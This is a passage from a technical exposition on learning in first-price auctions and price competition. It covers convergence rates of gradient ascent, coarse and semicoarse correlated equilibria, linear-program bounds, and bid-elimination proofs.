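| Price competition with elastic demand | (p − c) times the demand at p | No |
| All-pay contest | The prize, whatever the bid | No |

The class also includes auctions of several identical items in which each bidder wants one and the winners pay their own bids, and the generalized first-price auction for advertising slots, where higher bids win slots that attract more clicks. The number of rivals may be random. The second-price auction fits the formula with A = 0, but the theorem excludes it by requiring A and B to be positive below the highest cost. The theorem also requires that A, B and μ be continuous and that the break-even price never fall as costs rise.

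Neither approach fully covers elastic demand. The computer searches on price competition include it, but only for a few segments and without an exact proof.

For games in the class, Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener prove that learning converges to a single rest point. In the first-price auction, the players can start from any continuous bid function that never falls as the value rises and keeps each bid between zero and the value. The speed of learning may also vary with the value and, within certain bounds, with the current bid. These variations change how fast learning converges but not the point it reaches.

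In first-price auctions, the rest point is the symmetric equilibrium. In other games in the class, the rest point need not be an equilibrium, because learning only responds to small changes in price. In one example with two firms, the profits contain an extra term that cancels out of the payoff derivative, so prices converge to (1 + c)/2 however large the term is. If its coefficient exceeds 27/16, a firm with zero cost would earn more by charging ⅔ instead of ½, so these prices are not an equilibrium.

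### Rates of convergence

With n bidders and uniform values, an error of size E can occur only at values of at least E, because bids lie between zero and the value. Bidders with value v beat all their rivals with probability v^(n−1), so damping is weak at low values. At a peak of the error, the damping rate is n·v^(n−2), which is at least E^(n−2). The largest error therefore satisfies

dE/dt ≤ −E^(n−1).

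Solving this inequality gives exponential convergence for two bidders and a rate of t^(−1/(n−2)) for n ≥ 3 bidders. The table's values are for an initial error of at most 1.

| Bidders | Bound on the largest error | Time until the bound is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | e^(−t) | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1/(1 + t) | 99 |
| 4 | 1/√(1 + 2t) | about 5,000 |
| 10 | (1 + 8t)^(−1/8) | about 10¹⁵ |

The same rates hold for other value distributions whose density lies between two positive constants, though with different constants in the bounds. The rates cannot be improved in general, because from some starting points the largest error falls no faster than this, apart from constant factors.

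The slow rates for many bidders are less serious than they appear, because the errors that last longest are at very low values, where a wrong bid costs the bidder almost nothing. The earlier simulation with ten bidders showed the same pattern.

Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener also turn the result into an algorithm that works on a finite grid of values. The algorithm estimates the slope of the bid function from neighbouring bids and sets a lower limit on that estimate, so that a flat stretch cannot cause an infinite step. For two bidders with uniform values, it is guaranteed to bring every bid within 0.01 of equilibrium after about 9,100 rounds. For three bidders, the corresponding guarantee requires about 1.5 billion rounds, partly because the steps must be much smaller. If the gradient estimates are noisy but right on average, with bounded variance, the algorithm still converges to the rest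 point of the grid version with probability one, provided the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

This algorithm is closer than the continuous-time equation to the two methods used in the simulations, but it differs from both. A neural network changes the bids for many values at once, and SODA adjusts the probabilities of bids instead of the bids themselves. Extending the theorem to either method would require further proof.

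### Bidders who learn separately

The theorem and the computer searches require the players to share one strategy and update it together. Identical bidders would not keep a common bid function on their own if they started differently, learned at different speeds or received different random errors. Once their bid functions differ, the rate at which one bidder's bids change depends on the slope of the other's bid function, and the comparison principle no longer applies. Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener name independent learning as the main open question.

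A calculation with the simplest strategies is encouraging. Let two bidders with uniform values learn separately, each choosing only the fraction of their value to bid. Suppose the lower fraction is ½ + x and the higher one is ½ + y, with x and y small. Differentiating the expected payoffs from the section on potential functions gives approximately

dx/dt = −(4/3)x and dy/dt = 2x − (10/3)y.

The difference y − x therefore shrinks at rate 10/3, faster than the common error, which shrinks at rate 4/3. Near equilibrium, these two bidders become more alike as they learn, unlike the two players in the hawk–dove game. When bidders learn whole bid functions, one function may be flat where the other is steep, and this calculation does not cover that case.

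## What regret guarantees imply for auctions

The convergence proofs so far track how strategies change from one round to the next. Regret guarantees give another way to prove convergence, using only the record of play. In every game, the average play of no-regret learners approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. If that set contains only the Nash equilibrium, average play must approach it, whether or not the game has a potential function or a Minty point. This is the case in some auctions. Where the set contains too many other equilibria, researchers use stronger guarantees that hold for gradient ascent in particular.

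We can also infer more from average play here than in matching pennies, where the averages matched the equilibrium even though play circled it. That was possible because a mixed equilibrium can be the average of very different strategies. If the frequencies of bids approach a pure equilibrium, the bidders must be close to it in nearly all rounds, because a pure equilibrium can't be an average of different strategies. They could still keep leaving it, but ever more rarely, so last-iterate convergence does not follow.

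### Low bids without regret

Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction both value the item at 1. In equilibrium, both bid 1. *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (Ahunbay and Bichler, 2024) describes a coarse correlated equilibrium far from this one, found by Michal Feldman, Brendan Lucier and Noam Nisan. Both bidders always make the same bid, which varies at random. The probability that this bid is at most b is 1/(e(1 − b)), for b from 0 to 1 − 1/e (about 0.63).

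Each bidder wins half the time and earns 1/e, about 0.37, on average. A bidder who instead always bids a fixed positive amount b in this range wins whenever the common bid is lower and earns an average of (1 − b)/(e(1 − b)), which is also 1/e. Higher bids earn less. So neither bidder has any regret, even though the average price is only 0.26.

The bidders would do better if they could see the bid they were about to make and change it. A bidder about to bid 0.20 could bid 0.21 instead and win for certain. A correlated equilibrium rules out such gains, because no player can gain by replacing one particular action with another whenever it comes up. In first-price auctions with known values, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of Nash equilibria. But projected gradient ascent does not always approach the set of correlated equilibria, and the learning rules that do are more complicated.

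### When the set is a single point

With private values, a Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over the bidders' bid functions in which no bidder, at any value, can gain by committing to one fixed bid for that value. Average play approaches the set of these equilibria if every bidder has no regret at each possible value.

Ahunbay and Bichler first assume that in any given round all bidders use the same bid function, which is differentiable, strictly increasing and zero at value zero. Under this assumption, the first-price and all-pay auctions each have only one such equilibrium, the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, whatever the distribution of values.

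The proof is short for a first-price auction with two bidders and uniform values. Let β be the common bid function, with no bid above ½, and let gain(v) be what a bidder with value v would gain by bidding v/2 instead. Integration by parts gives

∫₀¹ ((1 − v)/v) · gain(v) dv = ∫₀¹ (β(v) − v/2)² dv.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the average gain is not positive at any value, so the left side cannot be positive on average. The right side is positive unless β(v) = v/2 everywhere, so the bidders must use the equilibrium bid function with probability one. Similar formulas cover higher bids and other distributions.

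In the earlier example where both bidders bid a quarter of their value, switching to half lowers the unweighted average payoff, because bidders with values above ⅔ earn less. Weighting the changes in payoff by (1 − v)/v makes their total positive, because gains at low values then count more.

The formula fails when bid functions have flat stretches, because bidders with different values then make the same bid and win equally often. Suppose both bidders bid zero at every value, and the probability of a value below v is v^α. A bidder with value v earns v/2 on average. The equilibrium bid, αv/(α + 1), would win for certain and earn v/(α + 1). Switching to it raises the bidder's earnings if α is below 1, leaves them unchanged if α is 1, and lowers them if α is above 1.

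Bidding zero is not stable by itself, since a bid just above zero would win every time. But when switching to the equilibrium bid is not profitable, bidders can mix zero bids with other bids so that no fixed bid would earn them more against the whole mixture, as in the example with known values. Ahunbay and Bichler give examples in which bidders with high values collude in this way.

Ahunbay and Bichler prove that even when bid functions can have flat stretches, the equilibrium is still unique in the all-pay auction under mild conditions. For the first-price auction, their proof requires a strictly concave distribution function, which means that higher values are always less likely than lower ones. Bell-shaped distributions usually don't meet this condition. Excluding flat stretches would also ensure uniqueness, but they don't know of a no-regret algorithm that excludes them.

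These results carry over to fine grids, but only for average play and only if all bidders use the same bid function in each round. Bidders who randomise independently do not meet this second condition. An algorithm can meet it by having a single learner draw a bid function with exponential weights and then score every bid against rivals who use that function.

### Measuring the set with a linear program

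To study separate bidders, Ahunbay and Bichler use a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of all combinations of bid functions. The constraints require that the probabilities sum to one and that no bidder gains by committing to a fixed bid at any value. The program finds the coarse correlated equilibrium with the largest mean squared difference between actual bids and equilibrium bids. If this largest difference shrinks to zero as the grid gets finer, the average play of all no-regret learners approaches the equilibrium.

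With 21 values and 21 bids, two bidders have 21⁴² combinations of bid functions. The calculations therefore use only the probability of each pair of bids for each pair of values, which leaves about 194,000 numbers. This simplification allows some distributions that no combination of bid functions could produce, so it can overstate the difference but not understate it.

Ahunbay and Bichler tried power-law distributions with α from 0.5 to 3, exponential distributions and truncated normal distributions, on grids of up to 21 points. In the all-pay auction, the largest difference fell roughly in proportion to the grid spacing for every distribution. In the first-price auction, it did so only for concave distribution functions, including the uniform one, and stayed well above zero for clearly non-concave ones.

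With uniform values, 21 grid points and bids at half the possible values, the worst case is that both bidders follow the equilibrium with probability 42/43 and both bid zero with probability 1/43.

### Test functions for gradient ascent

Projected gradient ascent satisfies other conditions besides low regret, for the same reason that the averages converged in matching pennies. Let h be any smooth function of the players' strategies. Along a continuous-time path inside the strategy set, h changes at the rate ∇h·F. The average of this rate up to time T is the total change in h divided by T, which goes to zero as T grows because h is bounded.

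The projection changes the path at the boundary of the strategy set. If ∇h never points out of the set, h rises at least as fast as it would without the projection, so the long-run average of ∇h·F is still at most zero. This means the players could not have gained on average by shifting their strategies slightly in the direction of ∇h. Each such test function gives one condition on average play. The conditions also hold in discrete time if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/√t.

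Ahunbay and Bichler (2025), in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, work out the conditions that come from quadratic test functions. Together, they say that a player cannot gain from either of these deviations:

- The player chooses a set of actions and, whenever one of them comes up, replaces it with a random action from outside the set, all equally likely.
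- The player arranges some actions in a circle and, whenever one of them comes up, replaces it with one of its two neighbours at random.

A joint distribution that meets these conditions is a semicoarse correlated equilibrium. Every correlated equilibrium is semicoarse. Every semicoarse equilibrium is coarse, because committing to a single action is the special case in which the chosen set contains every other action.

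In their example, player 2 chooses left, middle or right. Left earns 0.1 if player 1 chooses top, right earns 0.1 if player 1 chooses bottom, and middle earns nothing. Player 1 is always indifferent and chooses each action half the time. Player 2 could play middle in half of all rounds and the correct side in the rest. This would earn 0.05 per round on average, the same as always playing left or always playing right, so player 2 would have no regret. But replacing middle with left or right at random would earn an extra 0.05 on average, so no semicoarse equilibrium uses middle, and gradient ascent also stops playing it.

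### Semicoarse equilibria with private values

*Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* extends this idea to private values, where the deviations can depend on the bidder's value. The paper proves that every limit point of average play under projected gradient ascent is a Bayesian semicoarse equilibrium. Unlike the last-iterate theorem of the previous section, this result covers bidders who learn separately, provided their gradients are exact.

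The paper then uses a linear program to find the semicoarse equilibrium furthest from the continuous auction's equilibrium. The unknowns are the probabilities of every combination of the two bidders' values and bids. The values must follow their given distribution, a bidder's bid must reveal nothing about the rival's value, and no semicoarse deviation may be profitable at any value. These deviations can be combined in infinitely many ways, but linear programming duality replaces the combinations with a manageable number of extra unknowns.

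The main test uses the distribution function v², for which the equilibrium bid is 2v/3 and the set of coarse correlated equilibria stays large. With values and bids at multiples of 1/ξ, the largest mean squared distance from equilibrium is about 1/(10ξ). The root-mean-square distance is therefore about 0.07 for ξ = 20 and 0.06 for ξ = 30, the finest grid in the study. At this rate, reducing it to 0.01 would require ξ = 1,000. The program for ξ = 30 already has about 180,000 unknowns and takes 11 minutes to solve.

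These distances are measured for each bid rather than for the average bid, so large errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. For example, if the squared distance averages 1/300 over all rounds, it can exceed 1/100 in at most a third of them.

With uniform values, the distance rises and falls as the grid changes, depending on how closely half of each value matches an allowed bid. The set shrinks slowly when nearly all bidders have similar values or when high values are much more common than low ones. In the extreme case where both bidders are known to value the item at 1, correlated equilibria allow only matching bids among the top three, while the semicoarse set is much larger.

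For strictly concave distribution functions, the earlier theorem on coarse equilibria still applies, and it still assumes a common bid function. For the other distributions, the set shrinks in numerical computations on grids up to ξ = 30, but nobody has proved that it keeps shrinking to zero.

### Known values and tied bidders

Other results concern mean-based learners, which almost never choose an action whose average past payoff is clearly lower than another's. Exponential weights with a suitable fixed step size is mean-based, but projected gradient ascent, which keeps no running total of payoffs, is not.

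In 2021, Zhe Feng and colleagues studied mean-based learners with private values. Two bidders have uniformly distributed values, and both values and bids are multiples of 1/n. After a long opening phase of random bids, each bidder learns with high probability to bid within one grid step of equilibrium. The result applies to the bidders' eventual bids, not just their average, but the probability depends on the length of the opening phase. Low regret alone may not give such precision, since bids more than one grid step from equilibrium remained possible in the 2024 linear program.

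Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan proved in 2022 that when values are known and the average play of mean-based bidders converges, the bidder with the higher value wins and pays about the other's value, as in a second-price auction. The result does not show that average play converges.

Xiaotie Deng and colleagues proved convergence in the same year, but their result depends on how many bidders share the highest value. The table compares it with results for gradient ascent. It shows the strongest sense in which the top bidders' bids have been proved to approach equilibrium. In the last column, the proof shows that the bids come within about two grid steps of equilibrium.

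| Bidders with the highest value | Mean-based learners | Gradient ascent, quadratic test functions | Gradient ascent, cubic test functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | Last iterate | Last iterate | Average play |
| Two | Average play | No guarantee on an even grid | Average play |
| One | No guarantee | No guarantee on an even grid | Average play |

Ties matter for gradient ascent because the number of tied bidders can determine whether a deviation is profitable. Suppose the top bidders value the item at 10, can bid whole numbers up to 9, and all bid 4. A bidder who replaces 4 with a random bid from 5 to 9 wins for certain and earns 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1, which is 3 on average. This is more than the 6/3 = 2 that each bidder earns in a three-way tie, but the same as the 6/2 = 3 that each earns in a two-way tie.

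Ahunbay and Bichler (2025) prove that with at least three top bidders and an evenly spaced grid, semicoarse equilibria contain only Nash outcomes. Average play therefore approaches these outcomes. If everyone bids below their value, the strategies themselves also converge. In the example, each top bidder strictly prefers to bid 9 when the other top bidders bid 9, so play that comes close to this outcome stays close.

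With two top bidders, some semicoarse equilibria are far from the Nash equilibrium, but just changing the grid of allowed bids can remove them. When Ahunbay and Bichler replaced the bids 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1 with their squares, the computed bids were concentrated on the two highest allowed bids. Squaring moves the allowed bids closer to zero, so switching to a random higher bid costs less on average and becomes profitable.

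Price competition has no such borderline case if profit is a strictly concave function of price. The average profit from a random lower price is then more than half the current profit, so two firms with the lowest cost are enough.

### Eliminating bids one at a time

Ahunbay and colleagues removed the condition on ties in June 2026. In their model, the values are whole numbers v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ …, and every bidder bids a whole number below their own value. Only the two bidders with the highest values have to use projected gradient ascent, while the others can bid in any way within this limit. In average play, the probability that bidder 1 bids anything other than v₂ − 2, v₂ − 1 or v₂ goes to zero. The seller's average revenue is therefore at least v₂ − 2 in the long run. If v₁ exceeds v₂ by at least 2, bidder 1 almost always bids v₂ and wins.

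This would guarantee revenue of at least 0.90 from gradient learners in the auction where Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning bidders paid only 0.24 on average. However, gradient learners have much more information than the Q-learning bidders had.

The proof eliminates bidder 1's bids from the bottom up. Suppose it has already eliminated all bids below 4. Eliminating 4 requires a test function h for which ∇h·F is at least the probability that bidder 1 bids 4, however the bidders choose among their remaining bids. Since the long-run average of ∇h·F is at most zero, the average probability of a bid of 4 must go to zero.

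Let both top bidders again value the item at 10, and suppose nobody else bids 4 or more. The test function shifts bidder 1's probability from 4 to higher bids, and bidder 2's probability from bids of 4 or less to higher bids. There are three possibilities when bidder 1 bids 4:

- If bidder 2 bids more than 4, bidder 1 loses the auction and gains by raising the bid.
- If bidder 2 bids less than 4, bidder 2 gains by raising the bid. Bidder 1 would lose by doing so, but h gives more weight to bidder 2's gain.
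- If bidder 2 also bids 4, a random higher bid earns the same 3 as before, so a quadratic test function with equally likely replacements gains nothing.

Ahunbay and colleagues break this tie with a cubic test function. They multiply bidder 2's quadratic function by 1 − c·x₂, where x₂ is bidder 2's strategy. In this example, c is ½ for a bid of 5, −⅛ for each bid from 6 to 9, and zero for lower bids. The replacement bids are then more likely to be 5, the lowest bid that beats 4, and the deviation becomes profitable. The shift toward 5 fades as bidder 2's low bids become rare.

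The paper calls these functions cubic potentials, but the auction is still not a potential game, because the four-move loops rule out an exact potential. A test function only has to rise fast enough along the gradient while bidder 1 still uses the bid that is to be eliminated. It does not have to single out one equilibrium.

Eliminating a bid in this way assumes that bidder 1 never uses the lower bids, but those bids only become rare. Ahunbay and colleagues solve this by adding together the test functions from all stages, with weights large enough for the sum to work in the full auction. These weights make the bound on the number of rounds exponential in v₂, although the paper suggests that a better choice might make it polynomial.

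The theorem is about average play, but in continuous time the combined test function implies slightly more. The function can rise only by a bounded total amount, so the probability of playing the eliminated bids has a finite integral over all time. Since strategies change at a bounded speed, this probability itself goes to zero. Bidder 1 may still switch forever among the remaining bids. Extending the elimination argument to first-price auctions with private values is an open problem.
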